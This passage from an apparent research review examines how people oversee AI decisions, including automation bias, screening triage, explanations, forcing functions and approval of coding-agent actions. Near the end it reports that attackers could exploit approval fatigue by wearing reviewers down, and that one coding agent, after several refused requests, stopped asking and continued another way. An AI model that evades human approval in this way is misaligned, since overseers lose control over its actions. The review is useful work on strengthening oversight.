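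Brännström and colleagues find no group that the AI excludes in the minimal use, but they compare the uses at the ranking stage, after a filter has removed the 50 applicants who fail the fixed requirements. If an applicant has the required licence but ticks the wrong box, nobody at the municipality will see the CV that mentions the licence. The staff help to set the requirements, the interview questions and the scoring weights, but this gives them no evidence about any particular applicant.

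The alternative use is harder to judge because every applicant who passes the filter reaches the meeting, so a person could in principle still choose one the AI ranked low. But the staff would no longer have read and scored the CVs beforehand, and their main evidence would be the AI's ranking and the scores behind it. Brännström and colleagues rated the recruiter's question "Does this candidate meet the criteria?" as answerable in the minimal use, partly answerable in the alternative use, and unanswerable for the low-ranked group in the maximal use.

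The tool also did not show which scores came from the outside evaluators and which came from the AI, although the two scored differently. A person who has read a candidate's earlier answers may let them affect the scores for later ones, while the AI scores each answer separately. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave two hostile answers and then received low scores for many good ones. Someone reviewing the appeal could see that the low scores were odd but could not find out whether an offended evaluator had given them.

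After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates outside evaluators had scored, and the municipality began to record its informal decisions. Brännström co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, so he had an interest in showing that the method was useful. But the finding about the cutoff depends little on his judgement, since anyone can follow the steps in the diagram.

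### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

The alternative use would also change when the recruiter and the manager form their opinions. At present, each commits to a score before they talk. With the tool, they would come to the meeting without scores and start from the AI's ranking. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias, because accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it requires going through the detailed results for each candidate.

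Automation bias seems more likely among recruiters who have not read the CVs than among radiologists. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, but they had their own reading of the X-ray to defend. The recruiters would have much less basis for questioning the AI's ranking. This prediction is based on the structure of the process.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", say that a designer should decide, among other things, whether the person or the AI contributes first. Having the person judge first has two clear advantages. The person has to collect some evidence before the AI can influence what they look for, and their initial judgement is recorded, so anyone reviewing the decision can see how far the AI changed their view. The disadvantages are the extra time and the risk that people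 will defend their first answer instead of reconsidering it.

The radiology experiment offers limited evidence on order. In one part, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then judged the same patients again with it. Any gain in the second judgement could have come from the AI or from seeing the X-ray a second time. Across the whole experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that order affected diagnostic quality, although the radiologists got faster with practice.

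In another part of the study, 33 radiologists judged each patient four times, at least two weeks apart, with different information each time. Their probability estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. A long enough break therefore seems to restore independent judgement. Such a break could suit an audit of past decisions, but not a hospital that needs an answer the same day.

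### Letting the AI decide which cases reach a person

If people combine their own evidence with the AI's badly, one option is to stop asking them to combine it. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse where the AI was better than the people, but outperformed both where it wasn't. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow, because a team can fall further behind an improving AI and still make better decisions than it used to.

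Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to route their X-ray cases, given the radiologists' mistakes and the cost of their time. Most cases would go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few would go to a radiologist with the AI. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI. The result therefore supports better training as well as separating the work.

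The largest test of routing in practice is the MASAI trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the program also marked suspicious areas on the images.

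The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Earlier analyses, summarised in The ASCO Post, found that AI support reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, without more false positives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

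HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. AusDoc's 12% reduction comes from these rates, but the difference is roughly 82 women against 93, which chance alone could easily produce. The trial was also designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, so "noninferior" is the safer description.

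The evidence on detection is stronger. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, not d′, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the hit rate in standard screening as 73.8%. The rate in the AI group was significantly higher. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result. The AI group had more hits with the same rate of false alarms, so it distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better and did not simply use a lower cutoff.

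The trial can't show how much of this came from the routing, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the marks on the images. It does show that a screening programme can let an AI allocate much of its radiologists' attention without an evident loss. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a woman with a wrongly low score lost only her second reader. In the maximal use of the recruitment tool, no person would read the application of someone wrongly ranked low.

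If nobody interviewed the low-ranked applicants, the municipality would not find out that the AI had ranked some good ones too low. To catch this, it could have staff assess a random sample of them without seeing the AI's scores. If 5% of a large rejected group were strong candidates, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time.

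## How does the interface affect what the person takes in?

The interface determines how much effort it takes to find each piece of information and how likely the person is to notice it in time. A recruiter can't question the ranking of an applicant who isn't shown on the screen, and may not use all the information that is shown.

### One warning in four states

A factory scale that reads 5 grams too heavy may have drifted out of calibration, and the machine could warn the inspector. The warning may be absent, available on request, displayed but not noticed, or noticed.

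If the factory never installed a sensor for drift, the warning is absent, and the inspector cannot discover the problem from the screen, however carefully they look. If the warning is in a maintenance menu, it is available on request, but the inspector has no reason to open the menu when the weights look plausible. If a line of grey text at the foot of the screen reads "Scale overdue for calibration", the warning is on display, but the inspector has usefully noticed it only if they read it and realise that the red light may be wrong. After an accident, the manufacturer could truthfully claim that the inspector had access to the warning in every case except the one with no sensor.

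People can miss an error even when the screen shows it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online participants to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly went through a wall, yet in 50-by-50 mazes people still accepted some of these wrong answers. Another version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the colour only marked an error that people could already have found by looking carefully at the maze.

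Experts can also disregard evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

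These figures don't show whether a radiologist missed a feature or saw it and doubted their own judgement. They also contrast with the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists gave the AI too little weight. One possible reason is that the chest radiologists saw a probability, while the mammogram readers saw a single category.

### What a threshold discards

Most alerts, like the factory's light, start as a graded reading that a threshold turns into yes or no.

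The better of the two classifiers in the factory experiment had a d′ of 2.3, and 40% of items were defective. A reading exactly at the classifier's threshold leaves the chance of a defect at 40%, while a reading two standard deviations higher raises it to more than 98%. Both readings produce the same red light, so the inspector can infer only the average chance of a defect among all red-lit items, which is 82%.

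A graded alarm uses several thresholds to restore some of the lost detail. The table shows 1,000 items and a light with four colours. The light has two thresholds in addition to the original, one standard deviation above it and one standard deviation below.

| Light | Defective items | Intact items | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red | 224 | 9 | 96% |
| Pale red | 126 | 66 | 66% |
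| Pale green | 44 | 189 | 19% |
| Dark green | 6 | 336 | 2% |

The extra colours are most useful to an inspector who has other evidence. Suppose half the items are defective, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the inspector has a d′ of 1 and errs independently of the classifier. The classifier alone would sort 875 of 1,000 items correctly. An inspector who combined the evidence perfectly would raise this to 878 with a two-colour light, 888 with four colours and 895 with the exact reading. With only two colours, the inspector can rarely tell which of the classifier's decisions were close enough to overturn, so nearly all the benefit of adding an inspector is lost. Real inspectors, like the radiologists, would probably gain less.

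### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Let P be the proportion of items that are defective, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is right is:

(P × H) / [P × H + (1 − P) × F]

The table shows this for 100,000 items and a detector that catches 99% of defects and falsely flags 1% of intact items.

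| Defective items | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Defects with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 39,600 | 600 | 98.5% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |

The detector is equally good in every row. In the last row, there are so many intact items that 1% of them outnumber the defects by ten to one.

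The factory could raise the alarm threshold. If the readings follow the same bell curves as before, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the hit rate to about 94%. In the last row, nearly half the alarms would then be right, but six defects would trigger no alarm, instead of one.

Even a true alarm is little use to someone who already knows about the problem. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, note that clinicians often complain about prediction systems that flag irrelevant patients or patients they are already worried about. When the clinician is already worried, a correct alert still counts toward the system's hit rate, even though the clinician has learned nothing and has lost time reading it.

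### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

An inspector has to decide how to respond to the red light and to the green one. Human factors researchers use *compliance* to mean acting on an alarm (red) and *reliance* to mean taking no action when there is no alarm (green).

When one item in 1,000 is defective, a red light is wrong ten times out of eleven, and an inspector may start to ignore it. But an item with a red light still has a 9% chance of being defective, compared with 0.1% for items overall. If a second look reliably shows whether the item is defective, it is worthwhile whenever a missed defect costs more than about 11 times as much as the look.

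An inspector will find it harder to judge from experience whether a detector's silence is reliable than whether its alarms are. If one item in 1,000 is defective, a disconnected light that always stays green will be right 99.9% of the time. In a shift of 500 items, there is a 61% chance that no defective item arrives, so the inspector would have no opportunity to discover the fault. A long run of quiet shifts can make the inspector more confident in a detector that isn't working. The factory could prevent this by showing whether the detector is running and by regularly sending a known defective item down the line.

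A higher threshold makes red lights more credible and silence less safe.

### Confidence scores

Some systems display a confidence score with each recommendation, such as "defective, 82%". The score has to be calibrated, which means that recommendations scored 82% should be right about 82% of the time.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested confidence scores and explanations with about 100 online participants in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, close to people's accuracy alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. On the other two tasks, people who saw the recommendation and confidence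 score also did better than either the AI or people alone.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the confidence score caused the gain, because nobody in the main experiment saw a recommendation without one. Participants also found out after each review whether they were right, which few people can do at work.

A confidence score can mislead if the designer processes it carelessly. The review classifier's raw scores were poorly calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them before the experiment. On the law school questions, they scaled the scores of the two most likely answers to add up to 100%. If the AI had given those answers 30% and 20%, the participant would have seen 60% and 40%.

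### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is supposed to help the person detect a wrong recommendation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for law school questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, participants scored 88% with explanations and 89% without. The explanations increased agreement with the AI without helping people tell good advice from bad. An explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

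Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that highlighted evidence for a second answer when the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the design intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers also included highlights chosen by an expert as an upper limit on quality, but these did not significantly help with the reviews either.

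Explanations can lead people to overestimate the accuracy of an AI's answers. This problem may be worse with language models because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations had this effect on users.

### When an explanation is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that explanations fail when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In their account, a person weighs the effort of checking against the benefit of catching an error. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking, a person who can always spot the error by looking should check when:

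p × L > c

A good explanation makes the AI's answer easier to check. One study tested this by varying the size of a maze and the form of the explanation, with 340 people in the first experiment. In small and medium mazes, which people could already manage without help, highlighting the AI's route did not noticeably change how often they accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, the highlighted route led people to accept fewer wrong answers and raised their overall accuracy, so they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's advice.

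A second experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They described the same route, but following them through a maze of 2,500 squares is tedious. People given the directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation.

Another experiment varied the stakes by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching every error earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower rate. People accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake, which suggests that some overreliance comes from choosing not to spend effort on checking the AI.

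This account also explains much of what Bansal and colleagues found. A reader can't confirm that a beer review is positive from its highlighted phrases, because the criticism may come in the last sentence. To check, they have to read the whole review, which is the original task. The maze was an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer included a route that visibly broke the rules. At the factory, an inspector can check "rejected because it is 12.4 cm long" with a ruler, but would have to examine the whole item to check "rejected because of an unusual surface pattern", which might be just as true.

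More detail can help if it makes an error easier to find. *AI Watchdog (2026)*, a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it showed a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and even less when it showed a complete solution.

Studies of explanations also disagree because their designs differ in more than the type of explanation. Sivaraman and colleagues compare an experiment that favoured explanations based on similar examples with one that favoured explanations based on features of the case. The first showed people several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, but gave all the features equal visual weight. The second showed only one example, but its feature explanation drew attention to a particular region of an X-ray. These details may have affected the results more than the type of explanation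 did.

### Making people think before they accept

If people don't check an AI's advice because checking takes effort, a designer can require them to think about the decision themselves. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them on a task in which online participants found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

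Some of the 199 participants in the analysis saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to revise it after seeing them. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Design | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
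|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing functions, combined | 57% | 27% |

Forcing functions reduced the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, and forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages in the table imply that correct choices fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing therefore seems to have made people less likely to follow correct advice too, though this calculation is rough because the averages are adjusted. Some participants saw a confidence warning with the immediate explanation when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve overall performance.

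Later work gives only limited support for the benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested reflection questions on longer AI output. Their 214 participants each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained one planted error, such as a wrong or missing step. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

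People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered a changed step, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, which had no questions. The abstract's conclusion that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly rejected good work.

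The result is even less certain after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly, although its unadjusted accuracy was the highest of all the groups. The two rankings conflict, though Ghosh and colleagues describe them as consistent. Participants rated the changed-step questions as more helpful, even though the group that saw them accepted faulty work most often. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between such designs.

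*AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* adds that some researchers found that forcing functions could make automation bias worse. If a question appears before every decision, people may start to answer it automatically and feel that they have checked when they haven't. It might be better to reserve forcing functions for cases where the system is unsure or where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

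### How experts use separate pieces of information

Most of these experiments measure how often people accept advice, which reveals little about how they get from the display to a decision. Sivaraman and colleagues instead treat an interface as a set of cues, separate pieces of information that may each influence the person's reasoning.

The researchers studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. They observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complex patients from past records. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the patients and no AI for the other. The displays drew on similar past patients to show combinations of eight cues, including risk scores, unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a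 recommended treatment.

For one patient, an elderly man whose need for oxygen was rising, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Seeing diuretics mentioned seems to have prompted doctors to consider them, regardless of what the display showed about their merits.

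Another patient's display flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence about her heart, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The flag was a reason for caution, but checking it led them to treat her more boldly. The display also listed features that the patient shared with similar patients. The researchers observed no influence from this list, which gave the doctors nothing new to investigate.

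Some doctors also abandoned a plan because few others had chosen it; one said "pretty much nobody did that". Rarity is weak evidence against a treatment, because doctors may have avoided it out of habit. The interactive displays showed no recommendation about a treatment if fewer than ten of 100 similar patients had received it. A doctor who took the missing recommendation as a bad sign would mistake a lack of data for a poor result.

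These observations suggest how a display might affect a decision, but they don't show which cues improve treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and only five or six doctors saw each display for a given patient. Thinking aloud may also have made the doctors pay more attention to the screen than they would on a busy ward.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A dashboard displays many readings at once, while a chatbot provides most of them on request. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Both interfaces used the same simulated factory data, including machine readings, alarms and maintenance records. Each manager used one interface for three increasingly difficult tasks, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

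| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

People were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easy task, and may have been more accurate. On the other two tasks, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The overall pattern still supports Figliè and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot's advantages shrink as tasks require people to combine more information. This may be because a chatbot's answers arrive in sequence, so the user has to remember or scroll back to earlier ones, whereas a dashboard keeps several readings in view.

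Every manager did the easy task first, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effect of practice. Managers who needed time to learn the dashboard may have caught up because they had practiced. The chatbot also used GPT-4o, a much older model than those available now, and a better model might combine more of the information itself.

The managers reported less mental workload with the chatbot than with the dashboard. According to the paper's discussion, this advantage disappeared as the tasks became harder, but the paper's estimates show that it shrank and remained even in the hardest task. In that task, the chatbot's users found the work easier but got fewer than half the available marks, about the same as the dashboard's users. Finding the work easier is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood the situation. The managers seemed to partly recognize this, since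 they were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

The experiment does not test what happens when something important lies outside the question. If the scale drifts, a manager looking for something else on a dashboard may notice an odd weight. A chatbot's user would have to ask about the scale, unless the designer programmed the chatbot to give such warnings unprompted.

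### When more information makes decisions worse

Information overload occurs when a person has more information to process than they can handle. Figliè and colleagues describe the usual model as an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. Beyond that point, people find it harder to set priorities and remember what they saw earlier. The peak is hard to predict because it depends on how complex and reliable the information is, as well as how much there is.

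An experiment with managers is consistent with information overload but can't establish it. Average accuracy fell from 89% on the easy task to 49% on the hard one, which required managers to find and combine more pieces of information. Because they needed that information to do the task, accuracy could have fallen because the decision was harder, not because they were shown too much. A direct test would keep the decision the same and add information that people don't need.

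Some of the sepsis doctors complained about displays that listed unrealistic treatments, and one asked, "why do I even have to look at C and D?" But the diuretics example shows that a display listing only the treatments a doctor expected would have prompted fewer new ideas, even though it would have been quicker to read.

Time pressure makes this trade-off sharper, but none of the experiments on confidence, explanations or reflection varied the deadline, so they offer little direct evidence about urgent decisions. Suppose an inspector has ten seconds per item, needs four to examine it and takes two to read each number on the screen. The inspector has time to read three numbers. Reading a fourth would leave only two seconds to examine the item. That may be worthwhile if the fourth number comes from a new sensor, but another calculation from the same faulty scale would only repeat an error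 the inspector has already read.

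## What does a person see when approving an AI agent's actions?

The systems described so far give a person one output per case. An AI agent can turn a single instruction into dozens of actions, and the person may have to approve many of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment, such as a computer's files or a web browser.

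### One coding task from instruction to result

Suppose a programmer at the factory tells a coding agent, "The recorded weights are 5 grams too high. Find out why and fix it." The agent drafts a plan, reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, pausing now and then for permission.

| Step | What exists at that point | What the programmer would typically see |
|---|---|---|
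| Planning | A list of steps: find the code that records weights, subtract 5 grams, test it | The list, if the tool displays it |
| Reading files | The weighing program, and a settings file that contains a database password | At most, a request that names the file |
| Running a command | A script called setup.py and everything it will do | "python3 setup.py", with buttons to allow or deny it |
| Getting the result | The script's output, including a warning that it has overwritten old records | A line in a long log |
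| Editing | The old and new versions of the code | The file's name, and often the changed lines |
| Finishing | A changed program and a changed database | A short summary: "Weights corrected" |

The approval prompt for the command is the least informative of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt shows the command but not its effects on the files. The programmer could open the script and read it, but nothing in the prompt gives them a reason to. The same paper examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

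Prompts contain little information, and people don't always read it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter focused on the command or title.

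### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for agents, each named after the user's role. Like the ten-level scale, these levels run from full human control to almost none, but they describe the user's involvement in a whole task.

| Role | What the user sees, and when | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggestions and summaries while doing the work, mostly on request | Direct everything; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion |
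| Collaborator | The plan at the start, then the agent's work and progress throughout | Edit the plan and the work, or take over |
| Consultant | The plan, the findings so far, and questions when the agent wants advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | The plan, for information only, then a request when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
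| Observer | A log of the agent's activity | Switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, so even a very capable agent could be required to consult its user before every step. A programmer who only answers permission prompts is roughly what they call an approver. The programmer has the authority to allow or block a command such as "python3 setup.py", but has little context for judging it without having followed the work that led to it.

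An approver also depends on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request made only after an irreversible action as notification and not control.

The roles may be clearer to researchers than to users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) piloted a survey of developers that asked about autonomy in terms of these roles. Pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale from 1 to 5.

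### Finding errors in an agent's trace

A trace is the record an agent displays of its work, which can include its plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. For a person who was doing something else while the agent worked, the trace is often the main evidence of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of trace in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code.

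The first study used Magentic-UI's existing trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study added three shorter displays to the full trace and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

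| Display | Contents | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each display was paired with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and an agent can follow a reasonable process but carry out one of the steps badly. A list of assumptions can expose a different kind of mistake. If the factory's agent listed "the scale will always read 5 grams too heavy", the programmer might realise that the scale needs recalibrating and the code should stay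 as it is.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and the assumptions to the relevant parts of the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Outcome | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
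| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Its two extra correct judgements came from people accepting correct answers that those using the original trace had rejected. The 41-second saving could easily be due to chance in a study this small. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is a little stronger, though the confidence interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

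The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, which made the error more convincing. Participants could also use a web browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

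Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core vulnerability. The document also cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attackers exploiting it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

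*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of human approval for its coding agent, Claude Code. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

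About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

Anthropic had an interest in human review looking poor, because it was testing its own product and published the result to support replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Its article doesn't quote the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

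The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people would refuse such a command on their own systems. The testers had no code or data to lose, so they gained little from checking carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment like the testers'. Someone whose own database is at risk might check more carefully, and would know better which folders matter.

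The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Wu and colleagues' final survey suggests that higher stakes don't guarantee more care. Of its 203 respondents, 65 worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% reported approving some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show why the groups differed.

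Anthropic's usage data come from people's real projects but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are safe, so a perfectly careful user might approve nearly as many. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, which is more informative. Anthropic could test vigilance more directly by placing harmless commands that look dangerous in the projects of users who have agreed to the test, then checking whether they approve them.

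### Commands, plans and finished work

A programmer can approve each command, approve a plan at the start or review the work at the end. Each gives them different information.

| What the person reviews | What they can know | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | The exact action, while they can still stop it | Its purpose, its effects and what comes next |
| A plan | The goal and the general approach | Commands the plan doesn't mention, and later departures from it |
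| The finished work | The changed code, the test results and a log, if there is one | Actions that left no mark on the code |

In the factory example, the programmer is most likely to notice the wrong approach when reading the plan. "Subtract 5 grams" is a bad fix for a scale that has drifted, because every weight will be 5 grams too low once someone recalibrates the scale. The prompt to approve the command is the last chance to stop setup.py from overwriting the records. Someone who reads only the finished code will see the subtraction but will not learn that setup.py overwrote the records or that the agent opened a file containing a password.

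Carefully reviewing an agent's finished work therefore can't replace carefully checking its actions before approving them, and people who do one don't necessarily do the other. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would have trouble reconstructing later what their agents did.

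Refusing a command may also achieve less than the person intends, because it blocks only that command, whereas rejecting a plan rejects the approach itself. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

Developers often combine these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its output. Researchers have compared some of the methods, but none of the studies described here compared how well people catch the same harmful action in a plan, in a command and in finished work.

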